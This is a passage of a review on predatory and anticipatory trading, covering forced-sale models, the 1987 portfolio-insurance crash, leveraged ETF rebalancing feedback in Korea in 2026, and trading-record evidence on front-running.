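Rivals may also leave a distressed trader alone because they could be in the same position later. *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, 2007) starts with a single forced sale in which everyone has the same deadline. A predatory rival sells quickly at first, alongside the distressed trader, then buys back before the deadline. It gains only half to four-fifths of what the distressed trader loses, because trading in a hurry gets both of them worse prices from other investors.

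If a victim of predatory trading loses more than the predator gains, two traders who take turns being in trouble would both be better off if neither preyed on the other. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's 2005 model, the predator gains everything the victim loses, so holding back would not make the two traders better off as a pair.

Carlin and colleagues then model two traders who meet repeatedly. A trader who holds back when the other is forced to sell gives up a profit but can expect the same treatment later. They keep cooperating only if both care enough about the future and face similar risks, since a trader who hardly ever needs help has little reason to give it. Even if both are perfectly patient and distress is rare, the safer trader must be at least half as likely to become distressed as the other. When price impact is almost entirely temporary, the safer trader must be at least four-fifths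 as likely.

Cooperation breaks down when a forced sale is large enough. The profit from preying on a sale grows with the square of its size, so a sale three times as large is nine times as profitable to exploit, while the benefit of future cooperation stays the same. Traders therefore hold back on sales up to a certain size, prey on larger ones, and go back to cooperating afterwards. Such a market would look calm most of the time but lose its buyers during the largest forced sales. If sale sizes follow a normal distribution, about one forced sale in six is large enough to trigger predation in the least favourable market where cooperation is possible.

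Traders who meet in several markets find it easier to cooperate, because they can punish a betrayal in all of them. But when cooperation fails, it fails in all those markets at once, so crises happen less often but affect more markets.

Carlin and colleagues cite a case from 2 August 2004, when Citigroup sold 11 billion euros of European government bonds within minutes and, according to rival traders, bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. The rivals said this violated an unspoken agreement not to flood the market.

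Carlin and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when price impact is mostly permanent, because predation then wastes more money, whereas Schöneborn expects predation in exactly those markets. They differ partly because, in Carlin and colleagues' model, the seller's rivals must return to their original positions by the time the seller finishes, so they can't buy the shares and wait for a recovery. Cooperation in that model also depends on traders recognising who preyed on whom, which is plausible among a few bond dealers who know each other but much less so on an anonymous exchange.

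### Rivals who pass shares back and forth

Price impact may also fade gradually. *A market impact game under transient price impact* (Schied and Zhang, 2013) studies this case with two fast traders who must each close a position by the same deadline and who know each other's plans. If trading costs are low and they can trade often, both may switch rapidly between buying and selling, with one selling a large block to the other and buying a similar block back moments later.

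Schied and Zhang interpret this as protection against predators, who profit from the price trend that a large sale creates. A seller can erase the trend by buying back some of the shares. Suppose that selling 100 shares lowers the price by 10, and that 6 of the 10 remain by the next chance to trade. Buying back 60 shares then returns the price to where it started, and the seller has still sold 40 shares. In one of Schied and Zhang's simulations with about 50 trading times, some single trades exceeded 60 per cent of the trader's starting position.

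Trading volume can therefore be very high even though neither trader is willing to hold the shares, so high volume does not necessarily mean that buyers are eager.

When trades carry no fee or tax, being able to trade more often makes matters worse, because each trader needs more protection against the other. Schied and Zhang add a cost that rises with the square of each trade, such as a tax that charges large orders at a higher rate. The switching between buying and selling stops when the cost coefficient reaches a quarter of the immediate price impact per share.

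Even a much smaller charge can leave both traders better off. When both had the same amount to sell and could trade about 500 times, a charge coefficient of 6 per cent of the immediate impact reduced each trader's total expected cost, including the charge, by about 2 per cent. Predators pay more than ordinary sellers because they have to both sell and buy back.

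## What if the traders being anticipated must sell more as prices fall?

In most of the models so far, a distressed holder has a fixed number of shares to sell. The amount a feedback trader sells depends on the price, because feedback traders buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Traders who sell ahead of them push the price down and so cause part of the selling they anticipated.

### Buying ahead of feedback traders

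The standard model comes from De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*. Suppose a share starts at 100 and good news will raise its value to 110. The model has four periods:

- **Period 0.** The price is 100 and nobody has any news.
- **Period 1.** Speculators learn the news before anyone else and can buy. Passive investors, who still think the share is worth 100, sell to them.
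- **Period 2.** The news becomes public. Feedback traders buy in proportion to the price rise in period 1. In this example, each dollar of that rise makes them buy enough to add a third of a dollar to the new price.
- **Period 3.** The share pays out its value, which is 110 on average.

Without speculators, the price stays at 100 in period 1, so the feedback traders have no rise to follow. The price rises to 110 when the news comes out and stays there.

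Speculators who know the news keep buying past 110, because a rise of 10 in period 1 would lead the feedback traders to push the price to 113.33 in period 2. The speculators stop at 115, where the feedback traders' response (a third of the 15-point rise) is just enough to hold the price in place. In period 2 they sell their shares to the feedback traders and then sell short. The price returns to 110 in period 3, and the feedback traders lose 5 on every share they bought at 115. With bad news of the same size, the price would drop to 85 instead of 90.

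These speculators make money while pushing the price away from value, contrary to Friedman's argument. In the example, a few of them can do this because they know exactly what the news will be. When the early information is uncertain, risk limits how much each one buys, and more speculators produce a larger overshoot.

The result depends on who learns what and when. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds trading dates and a second signal to the model. Prices can then overreact, underreact or move in the wrong direction, and speculation can stabilise or destabilise them.

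### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Many large American investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall so that a fund's value stays above a chosen floor.

In a simple version, the fund holds shares worth three times the gap between its total value and the floor. A fund worth 100 with a floor of 80 has a gap of 20, so it holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth 94 and the gap shrinks to 14. The fund may now hold only 42 in shares, but it has 54, so it must sell 12, equal to a fifth of the original value of its shares.

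A member of the official inquiry recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that investors were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in this way. The inquiry, usually known as the Brady Commission (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), traced the start of the decline to news of a large US trade deficit and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. By Friday 16 October, the market had fallen by about 10 per cent in three days. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion by then, although their formulas required sales of at least $12 billion.

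Other traders understood these formulas and could see that the insurers had fallen behind in their selling. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms found that some aggressive institutions, including hedge funds, investment banks and a few pension and endowment funds, sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices. Their selling set off more selling by the insurers, and by mutual funds whose customers were withdrawing money. On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares in New York and the equivalent of another $4 billion through futures.

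This sequence closely resembles the 1990 model, but a record of who sold cannot show how far the market would have fallen without them. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes the most popular explanation, the "cascade theory", in which insurers' selling made futures cheaper than the underlying shares, and arbitrageurs then bought the futures and sold the shares. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted that this caused the crash. It thought the theory explained at most a brief realignment between futures and share prices, and that this realignment was a result of the change in the market's overall level, not its cause.

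### How leveraged funds rebalance

A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises investors a multiple of an asset's return each day. A fund that promises double the return might start the day with 200 in shares, bought with 100 of investors' money and 100 of borrowed money. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, they are worth 180. The fund still owes 100, so its investors have 80 left. To hold twice that amount in shares, the fund must cut its holding to 160 by selling 20 before the next day begins.

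The same reasoning works for any multiple. A fund with net assets A and multiple L starts with a position of LA. After a return of r, its net assets are A(1 + Lr), so it needs a position of LA(1 + Lr). Its existing position has become LA(1 + r). The difference is the trade it must make:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = A(L² − L)r

For the 2x fund, this is 100 × (4 − 2) × −10 per cent, or a sale of 20. The same formula applies to the portfolio insurer, with its gap of 20 as A and its multiple of 3 as L. This gives 20 × (9 − 3) × −10 per cent, or a sale of 12.

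Inverse funds, which gain when an asset falls, trade in the same direction as leveraged funds and in larger amounts. A −2x fund with 100 of net assets starts out short 200 of shares. After a 10 per cent fall, it has 120 of net assets and a short position worth 180. It needs that position to be 240, so it must sell another 60. Leveraged and inverse funds on the same share therefore add to each other's selling.

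The funds also lose money when prices swing back and forth. If a share rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent, it ends 1 per cent down, but a 2x fund ends 4 per cent down. The fund loses more because it buys after the rise and sells after the fall. The traders on the other side of its orders gain the extra amount it loses.

*The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (Cheng and Madhavan, 2009) is an early analysis of these funds. In *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?*, Tuzun (2012) estimated that a 1 per cent rise in broad US share indexes made the funds buy $1.04 billion of shares, and found that this trading added to volatility. But in a later literature review, Lenkey judged that many such studies had serious errors and that the effects were too small to matter, because the market had enough liquidity to absorb the orders.

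### Loop gain

In *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, Zhao (2026) argues that both sides could be right because they studied funds of different sizes relative to their markets. Zhao compares markets by their loop gain, which is how much further the forced trades triggered by a price move push the price, per unit of the initial move. For leveraged funds, the loop gain is the sum of A(L² − L) over all the funds tied to a share, multiplied by the price impact of trades at the market close.

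Suppose bad news lowers a share by 4 per cent and the loop gain is 0.5. The funds' sales lower the price by another 2 per cent. That fall requires more sales, which take off another 1 per cent, and so on. If g is the loop gain, the total is:

4 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 4 ÷ (1 − g) = 8 per cent

In practice this happens in one step, because the funds trade in a closing auction whose price determines how much they must trade. If the loop gain were 0.05, the 4 per cent fall would grow to only 4.2 per cent. At 0.75 it would grow to 16 per cent, and at 1 it would grow without limit. The feedback-trader example follows the same rule with a loop gain of one-third, which turns a rise of 10 into 15.

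Zhao's own formula also accounts for the other traders. A news-driven move is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − g/d), where d is the market's capacity to absorb orders at the close. Speculators who wait for the close and trade against the overshoot raise d above 1, which makes the overshoot smaller, but those who trade ahead during the day lower d. The market is thinner during the day than in the closing auction, so reversing an early trade at the close undoes only 43 per cent of its price impact.

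Zhao's estimates for the Korean chip maker SK Hynix put d at about 1.26 if speculators trade only at the close and 0.74 if they also trade ahead. At an average loop gain of 0.58, the simple rule gives a multiplier of 2.4 for a news-driven move. Zhao's formula gives about 1.9 without early trading and 4.7 with it. These figures are based on the assumption that price impact rises in proportion to order size. Zhao's final estimates, which allow for large orders moving the price less per share, are 1.50 without early trading and 1.69 with it.

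### Why the size of the funds matters

According to Zhao, anticipatory trading steadies prices when the loop gain is low and amplifies price moves when it is high. When a share drops during the day for no reason, the drop would normally reverse, which gives speculators a reason to buy. But it also forces leveraged funds to sell at the close. If the loop gain is low, the funds' sales will barely move the price, so speculators buy and the price recovers. If the loop gain is high, speculators do better by selling first and buying from the funds later. In Zhao's calibration, speculators switch from buying to selling at a loop gain of 0.29 for SK Hynix and 0.51 for Samsung Electronics.

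After public news, early trading adds to the overshoot at any positive loop gain, as long as the closing auction is deeper than the market during the day. The effect is negligible when the funds are small. With d at 0.74 and a loop gain of 0.05, a 4 per cent fall would overshoot by about 0.3 percentage points.

Early trades also enlarge the orders that the speculators are waiting for. Zhao estimates that in typical mid-2026 conditions, selling 100 SK Hynix shares before the close made the funds sell another 177 at the close. The speculators could therefore buy back everything they had sold from sales they had caused. For Samsung, selling 100 shares early made the funds sell only another 34.

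None of this requires collusion or a trader large enough to move the price alone. Each of Zhao's speculators is tiny, and a program that only follows price trends during the day might place the same orders.

Most American single-stock funds have loop gains between 0.03 and 0.10. The highest is 0.22, for funds on the bitcoin-holding company MicroStrategy. Samsung's loop gain averaged 0.25 and SK Hynix's averaged 0.51 after Korea allowed leveraged funds on single shares in 2026.

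### Korea in 2026

On 27 May 2026, the Korea Exchange listed sixteen leveraged and inverse funds tied to Samsung or SK Hynix. The two companies together made up about half of the KOSPI, the country's main share index. The funds' assets grew from 4.3 trillion won to 14 trillion (about $9 billion) within three weeks. Funds listed abroad, mainly in Hong Kong, added much more.

On 5 June, SK Hynix fell by 9.9 per cent. Leveraged funds around the world then held 21.5 trillion won of assets tied to the share, and under the rebalancing formula they had to sell 4.3 trillion won of the share. That was 36 per cent of a normal day's trading, and most of the selling had to happen near the close, when a tenth of the day's volume usually trades.

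The KOSPI reached an all-time high in late June, then had its largest monthly fall on record in July. In the three months after the launch, the index moved by an average of 4.1 per cent a day, compared with 1.0 per cent in 2025, and large falls triggered seven market-wide trading halts.

The AI boom that had driven up chip shares was also reversing, so the timing alone doesn't show that the funds were responsible. Zhao therefore looks for a pattern that ordinary news should not produce. US markets close about four hours before Korea's open, so traders in Seoul know how American technology shares moved before they start trading. If Korean shares respond correctly to that news, the next day's return should not depend on it, but if they overshoot, part of the response should reverse.

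The table compares the two Korean chip makers with ten other large Korean companies. It shows how many percentage points each group's return changed on the *following* day for each 1 per cent overnight move in a fund that tracks US technology shares.

| Group | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and SK Hynix | −0.09 | −1.76 |
| Ten other large Korean companies | 0.02 | 0.23 |

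Only the −1.76 estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a regression that pools all four groups, the estimated effect of the launch is −1.55. The two shares opened 2.06 per cent higher for each 1 per cent rise in the US fund, so about 75 per cent of the first response had disappeared by the next close. Using two other US funds to measure news gives figures of 80 and 68 per cent.

Zhao found no such reversal in American indexes with leveraged funds, or in eight American shares that have them, including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. A second comparison, with ten Korean technology companies, did not explain the reversal either. It appeared almost entirely after large news, when the funds have the most to trade. It does not seem to come from ordinary investors chasing trends, since they tended to buy the two shares after falls.

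The overshoot was already in the price when the market opened, and the price barely moved further in the closing auction. This suggests that traders acted ahead of the funds' orders. But Zhao's data do not identify who traded, and the evidence after the launch covers only two stocks over about two months.

### How much of the damage came from trading ahead

To estimate the funds' effect on volatility, Zhao fits the model to the Korean data, works out which daily shocks would have produced the actual prices, and replays those shocks with a loop gain of zero. SK Hynix's actual annualised volatility after the launch was 136.7 per cent, compared with 100.0 per cent in the replay. Samsung's was 115.3 per cent, compared with 102.1 per cent in the replay.

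Most of the turbulence therefore had other causes. SK Hynix's volatility was already 46.6 per cent before any leveraged fund tracked it, and the funds account for only about two-fifths of the increase since then. They added more to the price's swings on the way down than to the fall itself, which was 50.1 per cent from peak to trough, compared with 43.5 to 49.2 per cent in the replays.

Zhao estimates that the feedback cost holders of SK Hynix funds 1.38 trillion won ($0.91 billion) in nine weeks. An investor who put 10,000 won into a 2x SK Hynix fund at the launch had 4,790 won left at the end. Without the feedback, the investor would have had 6,554 won, so the feedback cost 17.6 per cent of the original investment. Falling share prices accounted for most of the rest of the loss.

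Zhao estimates that the funds' own mandatory trades caused most of this harm, even in the market where conditions most favoured predatory trading. When Zhao stops the model's speculators from trading early but lets the funds keep rebalancing, SK Hynix's volatility falls by only 5.7 of the 36.7 percentage points that the feedback added, and investors' losses shrink by about 10 per cent.

The reversal is an estimate from market data, but the volatility without feedback, the losses and the contribution of early trading all depend on the calibrated model, which has weak points:

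- The central estimate is that closing prices moved 1.66 times as much as the news justified. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.27, which includes 1, meaning no overshoot at all.
- The fitted model produces a reversal of 31 per cent, much less than the 75 per cent in the data. The interval around the measured figure is also very wide, from 17 to 132 per cent.
- One alternative way of scaling the loop gain lowers the funds' contribution to SK Hynix's volatility to as little as 18.7 percentage points.
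- The preliminary draft gives two different thresholds, 0.41 and 0.63, for the loop gain at which price swings would continue without further news. SK Hynix's average of 0.58 lies between them.

A follow-up paper, *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (Woo, 2026), tests part of the argument with public prices and fund assets instead of Zhao's detailed trading data. Woo estimates SK Hynix's loop gain at 0.42, reasonably close to Zhao's estimate, but the same method detects no loop gain for Samsung.

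Woo also finds that the funds on one share can distort another share's price. After the launch, Samsung's overnight returns began to reverse moves associated with SK Hynix's return during the previous day. The shift was larger than in any of 182 comparisons between other large Korean shares. Under a cautious calibration that borrows Zhao's loop gains, about 41 per cent of the variance in Samsung's closing-price distortions came from SK Hynix. A regulator who checked only Samsung's own funds would miss this effect. Woo's results support the claim that rebalancing feeds back into prices, but Woo doesn't test whether speculators traded ahead of it.

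### Why spreading out the trades may backfire

On 28 July, Korea's Financial Services Commission asked fund managers to rebalance earlier and at more varied times, partly to discourage others from anticipating their trades. Zhao simulated this and several alternatives for SK Hynix.

| Rebalancing rule | Annualised volatility (%) | Holders' loss (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day at the close, as in practice | 136.7 | 1,380 |
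| Two groups of funds, each at its own time and price | 146.9 | 1,858 |
| Five groups of funds, each at its own time and price | at least 155.7 | at least 2,235 |
| Once every two days | 143.2 | – |
| At the open for overnight moves, at the close for the rest | 120.5 | 592 |
| Fixed multiple of 1.8 instead of 2 | 132.4 | 1,173 |
| Variable multiple that limits orders to the auction's capacity | 122.3 | 743 |
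| Three-day average price as the reference | 116.2 | 237 |
| No feedback | 100.0 | 0 |

Some of the loss figures in the draft's text are lower than these, but they give a similar percentage increase for two groups of funds.

Splitting the funds into groups divides their orders, but each group must still respond to all the overnight news. Speculators know that news when the market opens, so they can trade ahead of every group at once. The price moves that the groups cause then build on each other.

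The simple rule shows why the result depends on how price impact grows with order size. With a loop gain of 0.5, a single auction doubles a price move. If halving the order halves its impact, two auctions have a loop gain of 0.25 each and together multiply the move by (1 ÷ 0.75)², or 1.78, which is less than the single auction does. But Zhao estimates that halving an order reduces its impact by only 40 per cent. Each auction then has a loop gain of 0.3, and together they multiply the move by (1 ÷ 0.7)², or 2.04, slightly more than the single auction does.

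Korea's fund industry described a different plan, in which managers spread their trades over the day but still use the closing price to decide how much to trade. Zhao's closest simulation moves some trading out of the closing auction but keeps the closing price as the reference. Reducing the auction's share from 49 to 25 per cent lowers volatility to 126.3 per cent but leaves investors' losses almost unchanged. Public records don't show which version the managers adopted, so the simulations can't establish that Korea's policy backfired.

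Rebalancing at both the open and the close works better because the funds respond to overnight news in the opening auction, before speculators can build positions ahead of them. But when the overnight and daytime moves go in opposite directions, the funds have to buy and then sell, which raises their total trading by about half.

Lowering a fund's multiple (L) reduces its orders more than proportionally, because the required trade depends on L² − L. Cutting the multiple by 10 per cent, from 2 to 1.8, shrinks the trade by 28 per cent. In July, Hong Kong's regulator allowed funds to vary their multiple from day to day, up to a maximum of 2. Zhao's simulations suggest that the benefit depends on when managers change the multiple. Limiting orders to what the closing auction can absorb helps much more than targeting constant volatility, which does slightly worse than a fixed multiple of 1.8.

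Of the rules in the table, using a three-day average price weakens the feedback most. A trader who distorts one closing price by 3 per cent moves the average by only 1 per cent, so early trading has less effect on the funds' orders. But the fund would miss its promised return by 8.8 percentage points on an average day. These errors would largely cancel out over time, though not for investors who hold the fund for a single day.

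### What Korean officials did and found

Regulators froze new listings of single-stock leveraged funds on 16 July. From 31 July, they required investors to deposit 30 million won before trading the funds, up from 10 million. Yoon (2026), in *One Month of Leveraged ETF Rules*, reports that trading in the funds fell by 92.5 per cent in August. Expected market volatility also declined but remained high, and SK Hynix still rose 12 per cent in one day after announcing a share buyback.

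The funds' rebalancing orders depend on their assets, so rebalancing may not fall when investors trade the funds less. Woo found that the funds kept most of their assets after the new rules, so the two groups of funds still had to make very large trades whenever the shares moved. An analyst quoted by Yoon also warned that a large price change could set off heavy rebalancing again.

In September, the Bank of Korea concluded that the surge in leveraged fund investment had widened share-price swings (reported in Han, 2026, *BOK: Surge in Leveraged ETF Investment Widened Stock Volatility*). It added that leveraged bets on Korean shares in foreign markets had increased hedging trades in Korea. The bank's finding agrees with Zhao about the funds, but it does not establish how much speculators added to the swings by trading ahead.

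At a parliamentary audit in October, the head of the Financial Supervisory Service admitted that his agency had hurried its reviews to meet the government's timetable. An opposition lawmaker said that approval took 29 days, compared with an average of 62. Jun (2026), in *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*, reports the agency's estimate that individual investors realised losses of 2.32 trillion won on the funds by 14 August. We cannot use that figure to confirm Zhao's estimate, because it includes losses from the fall in the shares themselves.

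SK Hynix shares kept falling after trading in the funds had collapsed. By 23 October, they were 58 per cent below their June peak, according to figures in *US asset managers retreat from Korea-linked leveraged ETFs* (Lee, 2026). This fits Zhao's conclusion that the funds had little effect on where the price ended up. Identifying who profited from trading ahead of the funds would require account-level records from the closing auction, which supervisors can examine but researchers cannot.

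## What do trading records show about anticipatory traders?

Researchers studying some other markets have obtained records that identify the firm or account behind each trade, which Zhao lacked in Korea. Even with these records, it is hard to tell whether a trader predicted someone else's order. Suppose good news about a company comes out at 10:00:00. A fast firm's program buys the shares a thousandth of a second later, and a pension fund's broker starts buying at 10:00:05. The records would show that the fast firm bought first and the price then rose, but they would look the same if there had been no news and the firm had predicted the pension fund's order.

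Researchers can distinguish traders who anticipate an order from traders who react to the same news by studying orders that contain no news, such as a fund's scheduled trades. They can also compare traders who could have known about an order with traders who couldn't. A third method is to check whether traders who sold ahead of another investor buy back when that investor's sale ends, because someone who sold on bad news has no particular reason to do so.

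### Fast traders and large orders

*Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?* (Aquilina and Ysusi, 2016) compares 26 high-frequency firms with slower firms that had no high-speed trading business, looking at trading in the shares of 120 large and medium-sized companies. Aquilina and Ysusi worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, the British market regulator, which had collected unusually detailed order records for 2013 from three exchanges. The records named the member firm behind each order, and the exchanges handled about 85 per cent of on-exchange trading in British shares.

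They first tested a claim that Michael Lewis made famous in *Flash Boys*. An investor who wants more shares than one exchange offers may send orders to several at once. A fast firm could see the first order go through, race to the other exchanges and buy there before the investor's remaining orders arrive. If this happens regularly, fast firms should trade, or withdraw their offers, more often between such orders than at other times. Fast firms did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases when the orders arrived in the same millisecond, and in fewer than 6.5 per cent when they arrived one millisecond apart. Neither figure differed significantly from the rate at other times.

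The result may not hold in the United States. London's exchanges are only a few miles apart, which leaves little time to overtake an order. British brokers could also choose freely where to send orders, whereas American rules favour the exchange with the best price, which makes an order's route easier to guess.

Over several seconds, the pattern was different. When a slow firm traded with a fast firm, that fast firm had started about 4 per cent of the previous ten trades if the slow firm's trade was small or medium-sized, and about 8 per cent if it was among the largest. Aquilina and Ysusi also applied a method that Hirschey had developed with a year of data from the American exchange Nasdaq. For each second of the day, they found the shares that fast firms were buying most aggressively. Slower investors went on buying those shares for the next 30 seconds, and the price kept rising. The effect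 was weaker than in Hirschey's data. Fast firms could produce this pattern by anticipating trades or by reacting to news sooner, and Aquilina and Ysusi could not rule out the second explanation.

Even clear proof that traders anticipate a fund manager's orders wouldn't show whether they harm the public. By reducing the manager's profit, they discourage the research behind those orders. That research is useful if nobody else would have found the information, but it only duplicates work if the company will publish the same information next week anyway.

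Tracking whole institutional orders shows more clearly who bears the cost. In the 2019 version of their Swedish study, van Kervel and Menkveld found that fast traders ended up trading alongside the best-informed orders. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, studied a regulatory change in Canada that reduced fast traders' activity. Afterwards, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but large institutional orders moved prices less, especially when the institution was well informed. Fast traders therefore seem to make small trades cheaper and large informed trades more expensive. News about particular companies is unlikely to explain these results, because the change came from a regulator.

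### Speed races and batch auctions

Fast traders also race each other to react to public information. When share-index futures jump, existing offers to sell the underlying shares are briefly too cheap. The firms that made those offers rush to cancel them while other firms rush to buy. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races with London Stock Exchange records. The records include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they can be used to identify the losers as well as the winners.

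Each of the largest British shares had about one race a minute. A race typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Most races were worth very little, but market makers charge all investors more to cover what they lose in them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that eliminating the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by 17 per cent.

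Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, perhaps ten a second. Arriving a few millionths of a second early would rarely matter, so traders would have to compete on price. But such auctions would do little about traders who anticipate orders several seconds ahead, because a trader who predicts a buy order can buy in an earlier auction. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's result that an auction stops predatory traders applies when the whole forced sale fits into one auction, so it doesn't cover a sale that lasts several days.

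### Funds with predictable orders

When a fund must replace its expiring futures, its trades reveal nothing about what the asset is worth, so they avoid much of the inference problem. *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2016) used records of individual accounts to study the United States Oil Fund between March 2008 and February 2009. Each month, the fund sold futures that were about to expire and bought the next month's. Its orders made up about 5 per cent of the day's trading in the expiring contract and 10 per cent in the next one.

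On those days, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, more orders were waiting in the book, and the market recovered faster from large trades. Bessembinder and colleagues found that more accounts than usual supplied liquidity, and found no evidence of systematic predation. They explain these results with a model in which even a single trader who foresees the fund's order improves the price the fund gets if temporary price impact fades quickly, and competition among such traders always improves the market.

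Brøgger's *Essays on Modern Derivatives Markets* (2021) examined orders that were about as large relative to the market but came every day. They came from leveraged funds that tracked futures on the VIX, an index of how volatile traders expect American shares to be. Anyone could calculate roughly what these funds would have to trade. Between November 2010 and December 2017, their rebalancing averaged 6.7 per cent of a normal day's futures trading, and it reached 58 per cent on the day after the Brexit referendum.

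The funds traded mostly in the 45 minutes before the market set its closing price at 4.15 pm. They moved the price by an average of 0.026 points a day, about half the usual gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect disappeared by the next afternoon. Brøgger estimates that this cost investors $34 million a year, or 2.4 per cent of the funds' assets, compared with 3 per cent a year for the oil fund. These figures measure the cost of making large trades rather than the harm done by anticipators, and the cost might have been higher if nobody had prepared for the orders.

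Brøgger's tests for predation rely on prices, because the data do not identify who traded. Larger orders moved the price less per contract. This is weak evidence that more traders came in to take the other side, because price impact grows more slowly than order size in many markets anyway.

A better test compares orders by how much warning other traders had. Traders had at least half an hour to prepare for the funds' response if the futures moved before 3 pm, but much less if they moved between 3 pm and 3.30 pm. The orders with little warning had more than twice the price impact per contract.

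Predators could produce the same result by moving the price before 3.30 pm, when Brøgger's measurement starts. But that early move should then have reversed too, leaving the price below its 3.30 pm level by the afternoon after a day of heavy buying. Brøgger found no significant sign of this.

Trading ahead of the funds wasn't reliably profitable either. A trader could have bought at 3.30 pm on days when the futures were up, sold on days when they were down, and closed the position at 4.15 pm. Before costs, this would have earned almost 1,300 per cent over the seven years. At Brøgger's lower estimate of trading costs, 0.03 points a day, the strategy was close to breaking even, and at the higher estimate, 0.05 points, it lost heavily. Its profits also shrank over time, as they would if more traders learned to supply the funds.

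The exchange may have helped by letting traders commit in advance to trade at the closing price. Someone with urgent private information would be unlikely to accept a price that might already reflect it, so a trader who made this commitment in effect showed that the order was not based on such information.

*Passive funds actively affect prices* is less reassuring about the same market. It links fund rebalancing to a distortion of 18.5 per cent a year in VIX futures prices, and reports large abnormal returns for traders who took the other side of the leveraged funds' orders. These returns suggest the traders were scarce or took considerable risks. Brøgger's sample ends five weeks before 5 February 2018, when VIX futures spiked around the close and many people blamed the leveraged funds. By late 2017, the funds' positions were equivalent to more than half of all outstanding contracts in the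 two nearest months.

In *Predictability of Order Imbalance, Market Quality and Equity Cost of Capital*, Bianchi, Büchner and Kozhan (2019) found that markets were more liquid and efficient when imbalances between buying and selling were easier to predict. This correlation doesn't show that predictability attracts liquidity.

### Pension funds that sell together

Many pension funds and balanced funds aim to keep about 60 per cent of their money in shares and 40 per cent in bonds. If shares rise by 10 per cent and bond prices don't change, a $100 portfolio grows to $106, with $66 in shares. The fund must sell $2.40 of shares to return to its target, and other funds with similar targets must sell at about the same time.

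Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, estimated how rebalancing affects prices. They could not observe most funds' trades, so they simulated 60/40 portfolios using daily prices from 1997 to 2023. Some rebalanced when they had drifted too far from their target, and others at the end of the month. For each standard deviation by which the portfolios' holdings of shares were above target, share prices fell by about 0.16 or 0.17 per cent the next day, depending on the rule. Almost all of the fall reversed within two weeks, which suggests that the selling reflected little new information about what the shares were worth.

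The estimated cost per fund is small. At the end of the month, the average fund is about one percentage point off its target, and a gap of that size moves share prices relative to bond prices by 0.39 per cent. A fund that trades 1 per cent of its portfolio at a price 0.39 per cent worse loses 0.0039 per cent of its assets, or about 0.05 per cent over twelve months. Funds that rebalance only after drifting too far from their targets lose more. Harvey and colleagues put the loss at 0.08 per cent a year in the January 2026 version of their paper, or $16 billion on $20 trillion of assets. A fund that rebalanced on a random day each month would lose less than 0.01 per cent if the other funds didn't change their habits.

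Harvey and colleagues argue that such predictable trades let others front-run the funds. A strategy based on their signals would have had a Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of more than 1. But they did not observe anyone front-running. In weekly data from American regulators for 2009 to 2011, hedge funds and similar traders tended to buy when pension funds and other asset managers sold. A hedge fund that sold for a few days and then bought back would not show up in weekly totals, so these data can't rule out front-running.

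The price pattern suggests that traders anticipated too little. Harvey and colleagues calculate each signal from prices up to the previous day's close, so anyone could have sold at that close. If enough traders had done so, the price would have fallen then, leaving no predictable loss the next day.

In an article for the CFA Institute, Harvey advises against announcing large trades in advance, whereas under the theory of sunshine trading, traders should announce them if they aren't based on private information. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because a published rebalancing policy shows roughly what a fund will do but doesn't commit it to a size and time. A potential buyer therefore can't tell how much more selling will follow.

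Parker (2026), in *Discussion of “The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing”*, considers the evidence indirect but credible. Parker warns that Harvey and colleagues chose parts of their signals by checking how well they predicted returns, which makes the results look statistically stronger than they are. Parker also thinks the cost is small compared with the cost of keeping 60 per cent in shares regardless of volatility or dividends. If the funds' rules were sensible, their trades might be moving prices towards the right level.

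### Brokers who leak fire sales

The clearest evidence of predation concerns confidential sales. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues, 2019) uses trading records that investment managers submitted to a firm that analyses trading costs. It identifies 385 "fire sales" between 1999 and 2014, in which a manager sold at least ten stocks unusually heavily for five or more days in a row. The average sale was worth $377 million and involved 22 stocks. Prices fell by an average of 0.83 per cent over the first five days and recovered after about twenty days.

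A selling manager used 29 brokers on average, but only one or two handled enough of the selling in a stock to realise what was happening. Barbon and colleagues, who call these brokers "aware", compared how often brokers' other clients sold alongside the manager with how often they bought. The balance was 11 to 20 percentage points further towards selling among clients of aware brokers than among clients of other brokers.

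The brokers' best clients, measured by trading volume or commissions, were the most likely to sell alongside the manager. They typically started on the second day of the sale, a day earlier than the average predator. In the ten days after the heaviest selling, managers who had joined in bought back 30 to 42 per cent of what they had sold. The best clients of aware brokers made about 0.25 per cent over ten days. Orders that went through aware brokers moved prices about 40 per cent more, which Barbon and colleagues interpret as the cost of predation.

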